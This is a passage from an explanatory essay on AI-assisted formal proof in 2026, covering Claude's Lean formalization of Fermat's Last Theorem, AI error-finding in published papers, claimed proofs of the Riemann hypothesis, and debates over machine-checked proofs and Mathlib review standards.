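Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, shared the news with users of Metamath, another proof assistant. He took it as support for their long-standing argument that formalization exposes unnoticed errors. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard listed the discovery of holes in old mathematics among the project's unexpected consequences.

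In this case, the published proof of a correct result was wrong. Decades of use had given mathematicians good reason to trust crystalline cohomology, but had not led them to check Roby's lemma.

### AI tools looking for errors

People did the formalization in the Kepler, liquid and crystalline cases. In 2026, AI systems began to do similar work on a much larger scale.

In July, Buzzard described an example from his own project in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He had given two AI models some classic papers on finite flat group schemes and asked them to write an exposition. The company Logos then ran its formalization tool on the exposition. The tool found a false claim that Buzzard had missed when he read the text, and produced an explicit counterexample. The mistake was in the new exposition, so it is not evidence of an error in the old papers. Buzzard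 was impressed that the tool proved the claim wrong, where a human reader might only have said that the argument was hard to follow.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including his own 2023 paper, and he confirmed all five. If "a few dozen" means 25 to 50, between a tenth and a fifth of the papers had a confirmed mistake. The sample is small, he chose the papers himself, and the number of errors the AI missed is unknown. He adds that such mistakes are rarely corrected in public, and that specialists pass the corrections on to one another instead.

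Google DeepMind has tried the same thing on a far larger scale. In early December it released Formal Papers, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) puts the number of papers at 27,939. Of these, 1,109 (about 4%) have a recorded "refuted key result", according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026).

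One of these records describes a slip like the one in Scholze's proof. A paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, always reaches its minimum. The AI gave an example in which the loss keeps falling towards 0 without reaching it. It then repaired the error by adding the missing condition and proving the corrected version.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,109 records reflect real errors. The AI may have mistranslated a theorem into Lean and then refuted the mistranslation, and the project had not contacted the papers' authors. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check whether the Lean statements match the originals.

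The collection also tests citations less thoroughly than Claude's proof does. When a paper depends on a major theorem that nobody has formalized, the project adds that "megatheorem" as an axiom, so the kernel checks only that the paper's result follows from it, much as a referee would.

For many papers, even writing a trustworthy Lean statement of the theorem is difficult. On 13 August, during Claude's run, Buzzard announced in Xena's *The Annals Challenge* that his team had written Lean statements, without proofs, of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. The set covers about 20% of the papers the journal has published since 2020. He called on people to state more, which he expects to be hard because many of the other theorems involve objects that take a lot of work to define in Lean. The challenge reports no errors in these papers, but it supplies an expert's version of what each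 one claims, which a search for errors would need. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, the funder's page on the project, gives the eventual goal as hundreds of statements from top journals.

### Few readers and long chains of citation

Machine checking adds most where a result has had few careful readers or depends on many others.

Small doubts add up along a chain of citations. Suppose, again purely as an assumption, that a theorem depends on 100 earlier results, and that each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error. The chance that at least one of them does is

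$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

This overstates the danger to the theorem, since many errors are as repairable as Roby's. A complete formalization is still valuable because it replaces the hundred separate doubts with one doubt about the checker.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to relying on machines for confidence in a theorem. They argue, as they first did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing, generalizing and absorbing it. They regard OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written papers as pollution, because it uses up the limited attention that this process depends on.

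Fermat's Last Theorem fits their account very well, because it has had so much attention that the machine check could add little. But if attention is as scarce as they believe, most theorems will never get nearly as much, and a machine check may be the most thorough examination those theorems receive. Their complaint that nobody understands such proofs would still stand, but a proof can be correct even if it is hard to understand.

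Buzzard is particularly interested in papers that assume results "known to the experts", which specialists believe but may never have written down properly. A Lean version of such a paper would make these assumptions explicit.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is very long, and very few people have ever understood all of it. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to it, in hundreds of articles. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large case had no finished proof until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of about 1,200 pages.

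In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification was more open to doubt than Fermat's Last Theorem, so a machine check could add more confidence, but the statement is also much harder to read. Buzzard points out on Xena that the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the regular families. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

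## Why formalizing a known proof differs from discovering one

When Claude's agents began work on Fermat's Last Theorem, they knew that it was true and that the proof went through modularity. When Wiles began, he knew from Ribet's theorem only that proving modularity would be enough, and nobody knew whether the methods of the time could do it. He also lost years to an Euler system that did not exist in the form he needed. Nobody who formalizes the 1995 papers can lose time this way, because the Euler system is not in them.

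A mathematician working on an open problem may not know whether the statement is true. For example, mathematicians tried for decades to prove the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) mentions that Claude has disproved it, so they were looking for a proof that does not exist.

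### Checking a proof and searching for one

Checking a finished Lean proof can take a lot of computing but no mathematical ideas, because the kernel only applies fixed rules.

In principle, finding a proof can be just as mechanical. A program could generate every possible text, shortest first, and check each one with Lean until one worked. But the number of texts grows exponentially with length. The proof that P ∧ Q implies Q ∧ P, `And.intro h.right h.left`, has 24 characters. With 100 characters to choose from, there are $100^{24} = 10^{48}$ texts of that length. A computer testing a billion billion per second would need trillions of times the age of the universe to test them all.

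There is also no general way to know when to stop searching for a proof. If a computer could calculate, for every provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could test every text up to that length. If none worked, the statement would have no proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. So if Lean is consistent, no computer can calculate such a maximum.

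A known proof helps because it breaks one long search into many short ones. Suppose a proof has ten steps of 24 characters each. Finding the steps separately takes at most $10 \times 10^{48} = 10^{49}$ attempts, while finding all 240 characters at once could take $10^{480}$. Neither mathematicians nor AI models search this blindly, but intermediate statements help them for the same reason. The Darmon–Diamond–Taylor exposition contains a long list of such statements, which experts had already concluded were true.

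Formalizing a proof still involves some searching, and the agents were bad at predicting how long it would take. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On day 10, a theorem needed for Langlands–Tunnell was estimated to take "weeks". An agent proved it in 2 hours 16 minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the difficult part. Both overestimates come from Anthropic's timeline, which is a selection of highlights and probably favours pleasant surprises.

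### What Claude started with

The agents had Mathlib, the 106 files adapted from the Imperial College project and the work on regular primes, and the mathematical literature. In several excerpts they recall that literature from memory, not always correctly. On day 8, for example, an agent needed the number of supersingular elliptic curves modulo 11 and at first remembered one. By a known formula, dividing 1 by the number of symmetries of each such curve and adding the results gives 5/12. A single curve can't give 5/12, because 5/12 is not 1 divided by a whole number. The agent then worked out that there are two curves, with 4 and 6 symmetries, which give 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

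People contributed very little mathematics during the run. Apart from encouragement, the agents got occasional priorities from Tianyi Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". These helped the agents choose what to work on, but not how to prove anything. According to Anthropic, the model was a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so it was not a specialized theorem prover.

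### What the agents had to supply

Mathlib lacked most of the theory that the 1995 argument depends on. The agents had to build Hecke algebras, modular curves and their Jacobians, and the Galois representations that come from modular forms, among other things. They could adapt some of the Imperial project's files for the deformation rings and the Taylor–Wiles method.

The agents also had to find new arguments when a standard one was hard to formalize. On day 5, an agent working on Mazur's argument needed to describe every line bundle on the reduction of the modular curve $X_0(p)$ modulo $p$. A line bundle attaches to each point of a curve a one-dimensional space that varies algebraically from point to point. A section chooses one element from each space, and the bundle is trivial if it has a section that is never zero.

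Modulo $p$, the curve $X_0(p)$ becomes two lines glued together at several points. The agent was using sheaves, which build an object on the whole curve from pieces on smaller regions. This would have been easy if the bundle were trivial on each region, but the regions also consisted of two glued lines, where a bundle need not be trivial. The agent got stuck and turned to algebra instead:

1. A function on two glued lines is a pair of polynomials, $f(x)$ on one line and $g(y)$ on the other. If the point $a_i$ on the first line is glued to $b_i$ on the second, then $f(a_i) = g(b_i)$.
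2. By a theorem of John Milnor, a line bundle on the glued lines amounts to a line bundle on each line, plus a rule for matching them at each gluing point.
3. Every line bundle on a single line of this kind is trivial, so only the matching rules matter. Each rule is multiplication by a nonzero number $\lambda_i$.
4. The sections of the bundle are therefore the pairs of polynomials with $f(a_i) = \lambda_i\, g(b_i)$ at every gluing point.

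For example, suppose there are two gluing points, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$. If the bundle were trivial, it would have a section that is never zero. A polynomial that is never zero, even in larger number systems, is a constant, so $f$ and $g$ would be constants with $f = g$ and $f = 2g$. Both would then be 0, so this bundle is not trivial.

This method, called Milnor patching, was well known long before Claude used it. The agent's contribution was to see that the method applied here and gave exactly the description the agent was already using.

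The best method also depended on what the agents had already formalized. On day 9, an agent wanted to show that the order of a finite group divides the degree of any function that the group leaves unchanged. It found a proof by counting solutions, which it called "a beautiful route". Multiplying $z$ by a cube root of 1, for instance, does not change $z^6$. The six solutions of $z^6 = 5$ therefore fall into two sets of three, and 3 divides 6. But the agent was working with $p$-adic numbers, and the theorem that counts solutions there was not available on the platform. Proving it would have taken too long, so the agent went back to its original plan. A mathematician writing for other mathematicians could have cited the theorem and used the counting proof.

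Some of the work had no mathematical content. For example, one file failed to compile because Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for two unrelated things, a family of groups and a function from calculus.

### The failed attempts and Prove2Me

Claude's first attempts to formalize the theorem failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab, they also duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the finished proof, or roughly 700,000 lines, still come from these attempts.

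The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me. The platform's graph of statements showed the agents which results they could work on next, so the plan no longer depended on what an agent could remember. The platform also checks each proof separately, so the agents did not have to merge their changes through a single queue. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of merging as the main bottleneck for earlier large teams of agents.

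Each theorem on the platform also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for an existing result before they state a new one. Even so, by Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file.

DAPLab concludes that the environments agents work in "matter as much as the models themselves". The Fermat run gives some support to this, because the earlier attempts at the same goal failed without the platform. But a fair test would change only the platform, and Anthropic does not say whether it used the same model each time.

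Chen and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. On Prove2Me, six agents running on two consumer subscriptions formalized a machine-learning textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines of Lean. An earlier system without the platform had used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines. But the Prove2Me project also had newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate their effect from the platform's.

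### From 129 pages to 13 million lines

The two 1995 papers total 129 pages, so the Lean proof has about 100,000 lines for every page. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length the "de Bruijn factor". The combinatorics textbook has about 500 pages, so its formalization has only 260 lines per page.

Much of the nearly 400-fold difference per page between Wiles and the textbook probably comes from the work that the 1995 papers cite, rather than from the difficulty of Wiles's own pages. The agents had to formalize the parts of that work they needed, and Mazur's 1977 paper on rational points alone has 154 pages, more than the two 1995 papers combined. Machine-generated text also inflates the Lean proof. For example, preambles that hold Lean's settings fixed for each proof make up 31% of its bytes.

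The six billion output tokens come to about 460 per line of the finished proof. A line of code rarely has more than a few dozen tokens, so most of what the model wrote must have been reasoning, messages to other agents and failed attempts. Producing the proof took a lot of searching, even though the agents knew the general argument in advance.

### Mathematical work without a new theorem

By most ordinary standards, the agents did real mathematics, and a graduate student who worked through a difficult paper as thoroughly would deserve credit for it. The agents chose definitions, decided which lemmas to prove and proved steps that the exposition left out. They also corrected one another. On day 3, for example, one agent planned a proof around the claim that certain functions have series whose denominators stay bounded. Another agent pointed out that the series for $1/(pj+1)$, where $j$ is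 a standard modular function, has denominators that include ever higher powers of $p$.

In his comment for Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard was impressed by the range of the work, which covers algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory. He also thought it showed that AI-formalized results are now robust enough for others to build on. This is compatible with his low opinion of what the proof adds mathematically, which was about what number theorists could learn from it.

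Mathematicians learned no important new theorem from the formalization. Some of its 533,000 minor lemmas have probably never appeared in print, but hardly anyone would want them for another purpose. Xena notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last entry without a formal proof on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, a formalization benchmark that is about 20 years old. Every theorem on that list already had an accepted proof. A few days after the release, Computational Complexity remarked that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir".

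The Fermat run is strong evidence that Claude can carry out a long, technical plan, but much weaker evidence that it could have come up with the plan, because the ideas that took Wiles years were already in the literature.

The abilities to formalize a known proof and to discover a new one overlap, however. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes Lean while working on new problems, and seems to test its ideas with partial formal proofs, much as it does with numerical experiments. Several results from the second half of 2026 are better evidence of discovery than the Fermat formalization.

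### More zeros on the critical line

The zeros of the zeta function, a function of a complex number, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. On 10 August, while the Fermat run was under way, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised this figure to 67.2%.

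Nobody had given Claude a proof strategy to follow. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 agents then worked for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas with help from 13 others, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. The rest checked the arguments or wrote the paper. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but the attempt produced the improved bound as a by-product.

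Claude's proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, who found a way to use an older method without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude put all the zeros into one quadratic form, where those on the line contribute positive directions and those off it contribute negative ones. It then used an inequality that needs only two overall totals.

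A simple inequality of this type shows why two totals can be enough. If some numbers $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ have a positive sum, then

$$\text{how many of them are positive} \;\geq\; \frac{(\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \cdots + \lambda_n^2}.$$

For instance, the numbers 3, 2, 2 and −1 have sum 6, and their squares add up to 18. From these two totals alone, we can conclude that at least 36/18 = 2 of the numbers are positive, and in fact three are.

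Claude and another Anthropic employee also produced a Lean proof of the new bound, which passed comparator. People still had to judge whether the result was new and how it related to earlier work. Claude had searched 54 papers for an earlier version. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument and wrote a short version for experts, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Goldston was a good choice because he was one of the four mathematicians whose work Claude had used.

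The discovery took 31 million output tokens, about 1/190 of what the Fermat formalization used, so the amount of computing behind a result is a poor guide to how original it is.

### OpenAI's results on fluids and algebra

On 8 September, four days after the release of the Fermat proof, OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids always give sensible answers. OpenAI's model proved that they do not. In rare cases, Scientific American explains, the equations make a fluid's speed infinite at some points. OpenAI published a Lean proof along with the result.

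In this case, the AI may have started with part of the route. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started a research programme on this kind of breakdown, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was following it with Alpöge. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that they were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. A commenter on Computational Complexity argues that choosing a path is the hardest part of research, and that AI agents with a proof checker can explore a path once people have found a promising one. If the AI did start from a path that people had found, its discovery was partly like formalization, which follows a known proof.

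The kernel cannot determine who deserves credit. It also does not check the written proof, which Bastounis and colleagues showed does not correspond to the Lean version, so readers still have to check the written proof themselves.

Mathematicians have started to treat Lean as a condition for announcing a result. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released three results of his own with Lean proofs. He held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

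OpenAI's large release of papers in October shows why someone also has to compare the Lean statement with the paper's claim. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count of the results that came with Lean code. For around 38 out of 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily think that the kernel had checked the whole conjecture.

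### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Scientific American reported on Claude's new bound and wrote that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with the generalized version for Dirichlet $L$-functions, a family of functions similar to the zeta function.

Alpöge had a large part in the discovery. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a *Quanta* report of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started from a simpler mathematical setting and steered the search towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Peng had a much less active role in the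 Fermat run, where the literature already provided the direction.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that he tried to produce a written version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Referees therefore had nothing to read in the usual way. Computer checks of trillions of zeros had given people good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but it had no accepted proof. Confidence in the new proof therefore had to come from the formal check, whereas confidence in Wiles's proof had already come from referees and thirty years of use.

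Outsiders carried out that check quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. He used Lean 4.33.1, which includes the soundness fixes of 21 August. Nanoda and a newer checker, con-leche, each accepted the complete proof in under half an hour. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on his university's computers, and Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

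The day after the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, the people who maintain Lean and its library said they had full confidence in it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) adds that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Outsiders checked the Fermat proof much less before its release, but the Riemann proof needed the checks more because nothing else supported it.

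People still had to check that the formal statement was right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The joint declaration covers this original hypothesis. For the generalized version, readers have to study the additional statements, each of which Rubinstein displays and explains.

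On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a conventional manuscript, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Even if they had found none, their search could not have shown that the draft was free of errors, whereas Alpöge's proof had already passed a check of every step.

People already understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude translated it into Lean. For the Riemann hypothesis, people have to translate the Lean proof into mathematics they can understand, and that work has barely begun. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted, with the help of three AI systems, a 265-page attempt to explain the argument for the zeta function in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully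 prove any of them.

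## What a machine check leaves to human readers

A referee judges whether a proof is correct, but also tells the editor whether the result is new and important and whether the paper is clear and fair to earlier work. Later readers usually want to learn why the theorem holds. Lean's kernel settles whether the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, but it does very little to answer these other questions.

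### Novelty, importance and credit

The kernel checks a proof against its statement, not against the literature, so its check doesn't show whether a result is new. For Fermat's Last Theorem this hardly matters, because Wiles's earlier proof is well known.

The kernel also doesn't measure importance. It accepts 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way. If results were ranked by how many later theorems use them, routine lemmas would score highest. The final theorem would score close to zero, since almost nothing in Claude's code depends on it.

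Lean is more useful for crediting earlier work. It records exactly which theorems each proof uses, so an author cannot forget to list one. But it records only logical dependence. If an agent took an idea from Ribet's 1990 paper and wrote its own proof, Lean would not link that proof to Ribet, and people would have to add the credit themselves. Anthropic acknowledges the files it adapted from other projects, and its timeline cites 16 works.

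### Why a hypothesis is there

To understand a theorem, a reader often asks what would go wrong without one of its hypotheses. On day 7 of the run, an agent asked this about a statement on Galois representations that assumed the prime $p$ was not 2. It found the reason in a standard fact about traces, which for a $2 \times 2$ matrix $A$ comes down to the formula

$$\det A = \tfrac12\left((\operatorname{tr} A)^2 - \operatorname{tr}(A^2)\right).$$

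Suppose two representations by 2×2 matrices have the same traces for every rearrangement of the algebraic numbers. If $A$ is the matrix of one rearrangement, $A^2$ is the matrix of doing it twice, so the formula $\det A = \frac{1}{2}\left((\operatorname{tr} A)^2 - \operatorname{tr}(A^2)\right)$ shows that the determinants agree too. Irreducible representations with the same traces and determinants are equivalent. This argument fails modulo 2 because the formula requires dividing by 2.

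The kernel checks only that anyone who uses the theorem supplies a proof that $p \neq 2$. It would also accept a pointless hypothesis. The agent's explanation is in the excerpts that Anthropic published, but the code has no comments, so someone who reads only the code has to work out the reason for the hypothesis again.

### Claude's account of its own code

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how its proof compared with the Imperial College project. Claude answered that the same kernel checks both, so they do not differ in correctness. It described its own work as a finished proof in 60,474 almost entirely machine-written files, and the Imperial project as an unfinished library for people to read, reuse and maintain.

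There are about two files per theorem, probably because Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs apart. Anthropic removed the agents' notes from the code before publication because the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Many lemmas have machine-generated names. A person reading one line a second, eight hours every day, would need a year to read the 10.5 million lines that are not boilerplate.

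About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copied code, which makes the proof long and hard to improve. Someone who improved a lemma that appears in over 300 files would have to replace it in all of them, whereas a well-organized library would need only one change.

The code also takes a lot of work to keep up to date. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files, and Lean 4.34 came out ten days after Anthropic released the proof. Only people who want to build on the code need these repairs, since anyone can recheck an exported copy of the proof without them.

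Claude also quotes a statement in the project's internal documentation that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics". People have read very little of it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard asked an AI agent to find every line that was not part of a definition or a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a harmless convenience tactic. If the agent missed nothing, this is useful evidence that the code contains no hidden program that bypasses the kernel, but the check did not involve reading the mathematics.

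Moving between files in Lean can be slow in such a large project, so Anthropic supplied web pages for browsing the code. Buzzard found these easier to use, according to Xena's account of his check. Anthropic also published a written walk-through of the proof.

### Why Mathlib would not take the proof

Anthropic has not proposed the code for inclusion in Mathlib, and the project's README describes it as unsuitable in its present form. Over 900 of its files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with only two files in Mathlib itself. The code also breaks Mathlib's rules on documentation, line length and computation limits. A program could fix some of these problems, but theorems in Mathlib are also supposed to be in general form, and Claude proved the deep ones only in special cases.

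The rule on understanding would be harder to satisfy, because nobody could honestly vouch for 13 million lines written in 11 days. Mathlib does not ban AI, but the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires contributors to disclose which tools they used and how, to be able to vouch for all the code they submit, and to understand everything an AI wrote. Otherwise they leave the real work to the reviewers.

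Mathlib's reviewers are volunteers who already have more work than they can handle. The library had just under 2,000 open contributions in September 2025, over 2,600 by mid-2026 and around 3,000 by September 2026, with more than 600 of those active in the review queue. Buzzard told The Next Web that Mathlib does not currently accept reviews by AI. By his count on Xena, the library took nine years to reach 2.3 million lines. At that average rate, people would need about 50 years to add 13 million more, although removing the duplicates would shorten this considerably.

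In February, Buzzard (2026) questioned how much these standards should matter. In *sloplib*, a thread on Lean's forum, he asked what exactly was wrong with letting AI write library code. He needed many facts about elliptic curves for his own project, and progress was slow. He suggested that AI could formalize the Tate curve, a standard construction, though he expected the proofs to be very long. Six months later, Claude's agents formalized enough about Tate curves for their proof, and the code has many of the faults he predicted.

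Johan Commelin, who led the liquid tensor experiment, gave the opposite view in the Zulip Chat Archive later that month. Speaking for himself, not Mathlib, he wrote that such code is too easy to generate and that it is unclear why people should spend time reviewing it. He did not want to risk the library's quality on code that nobody had tested in use. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, attributes a compromise to Commelin and Kim Morrison, which is to send AI-generated contributions to a separate library called "merely true".

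Claude suggested a more modest use for its own code. People could write new Mathlib versions of the parts the library lacks, such as Hecke algebras and modular curves, and consult Claude's files as worked examples. The Imperial project already works in much the same way. People review every change to it, and Mathlib has a special label for contributions from it. Buzzard still intends to deliver these contributions, along with the document for exploring the modern proof.

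Other AI-assisted projects have done more to make their code reusable:

- **The Poincaré conjecture.** This theorem characterizes the three-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians reviewed the main intermediate statements before or during the formalization, partly so that others could build on them. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that a successful check of Fermat's Last Theorem does not make its definitions ready for reuse. The Poincaré team still plans to remove duplication from its own code.
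- **Sullivan's theorem.** This result describes what happens when one applies a rational function over and over. According to *Formalization of Sullivan's No Wandering Domains Theorem in Lean* (2026), people designed the overall structure and Claude models wrote the details. People then cleaned up the code by hand, removing repeated arguments and standardizing names.

These examples suggest that the state of Claude's Fermat code reflects the goal of the run at least as much as the limits of AI. The agents had to prove one theorem in a form the kernel would accept, and clean code would not have counted towards that.

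### DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis

In their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against the movement to verify computer programs with formal proofs. They saw a proof as a message from one person to others, and thought a formal derivation that nobody reads could not do what a proof does, even if every step was valid. In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply the same view to Lean and raise three main objections.

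The first is that somebody has to check the definitions. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is

$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame, which has a hole through it, gives 0. Euler had not excluded such shapes, and mathematicians needed about another century to find the right definition. A machine check of a badly stated theorem would not have helped. This objection has very little force for the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but much more for the theorems about modularity inside the proof.

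Second, they object that a checker is itself software that people have to trust. They worry that one undetected false lemma in a shared library could spread to everything that depends on it. The summer's soundness bugs show the worry is reasonable. But ordinary citation carries the same risk, as Roby's lemma showed, and a bad lemma in Claude's code would not affect Wiles's proof.

The third objection, from DeMillo and Lipton, is that a machine-checked proof conveys only whether the theorem was verified and gives nobody a method to use elsewhere. This is mostly right for the Fermat code. Wiles's argument gave number theorists modularity lifting, which they used to prove Serre's conjecture and much else, and nobody has yet taken a comparable idea from the 13 million lines of Lean. But the loss would be serious only if the Lean proof had replaced Wiles's papers, which are still available to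 read.

DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". This prediction was already wrong when they published it, because Claude's proof had passed Lean's check more than ten weeks earlier. Their account of how mathematicians come to trust a theorem holds up better in this case.

Buzzard's practice suggests a reply to their worry about wasted attention. In July, a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. In an ordinary finite group with $n$ elements, adding any element to itself $n$ times gives zero. Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for group schemes, which are groups described by equations. The AI claimed a counterexample of order 4. Buzzard recounts on Xena that he refused to read the argument and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and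 had 1,076 lines. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that it used only Mathlib's definitions, stated the right result and compiled.

With Lean, he didn't have to read 12 pages that might have been wrong, and he could decide after the check whether the idea was worth studying. DeMillo and Lipton could accept this use, since they allow that a Lean check gives some grounds for belief and do not want to ban such proofs. They would object if mathematicians stopped at the check.

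### Thurston on understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the leading geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that producing theorems is not the goal in itself. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought that few people really doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why four colours were enough, which the calculation did not show.

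When the Lean proof appeared, number theorists had known for three decades why a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would lead to an impossible modular form. They already had an explanation of why the theorem is true, which is probably one reason the Lean proof caused so little controversy.

Thurston also described how a proof gets longer as it goes from a conversation to a talk to a paper. Two specialists can often exchange the main idea in minutes. A talk to others in the field takes an hour, and the paper takes 15 or 20 pages, which they need hours or days to read. At each stage, the author spells out more of what an expert would supply without thinking. The Lean proof is the last stage of this process and leaves nothing to the reader's judgment. That is ideal for a kernel, but it gives an expert, who reads mainly to find the idea, far more to search through.

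Formal definitions can also hide the different ways people understand a concept. Thurston listed several ways to think about a derivative, such as the slope of a tangent or the speed at an instant, and warned that the differences between them tend to disappear in a precise definition. For example, a reader would not learn the geometric picture of modularity from Claude's definition.

### Jaffe and Quinn's reply

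Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized mathematicians for announcing results without full proofs and had used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Thurston was defending his way of working as well as describing mathematics in general.

Both sides used Wiles's proof as evidence while its gap was still open. Thurston wrote that experts, judging by the high-level ideas, had quickly come to believe the proof was basically correct, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December 1993, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that the details were still inconclusive and the result uncertain, and concluded that "the written documents really are primary".

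The outcome supports Jaffe and Quinn on checking. The experts had been convinced by high-level ideas that included the faulty Euler system, and the problem was found only in the written details. Thurston was right that the experts judged the overall strategy well, since most of it survived, but they could not tell from the strategy whether the proof was complete.

Jaffe and Quinn valued rigorous papers partly because readers master a subject by working through the details and find techniques there for other problems. The Lean proof has all the rigour they asked for, but in its present form it would be a poor way to master the subject. A student would do much better with the Darmon–Diamond–Taylor exposition.

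*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) makes a related distinction between formalization as code that merely verifies a final statement and formalization as people learning Lean and making it their own, and prefers the second. Claude's run achieved the first, while the Imperial project is much closer to the second because people have to understand what they contribute.

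### What could change for referees

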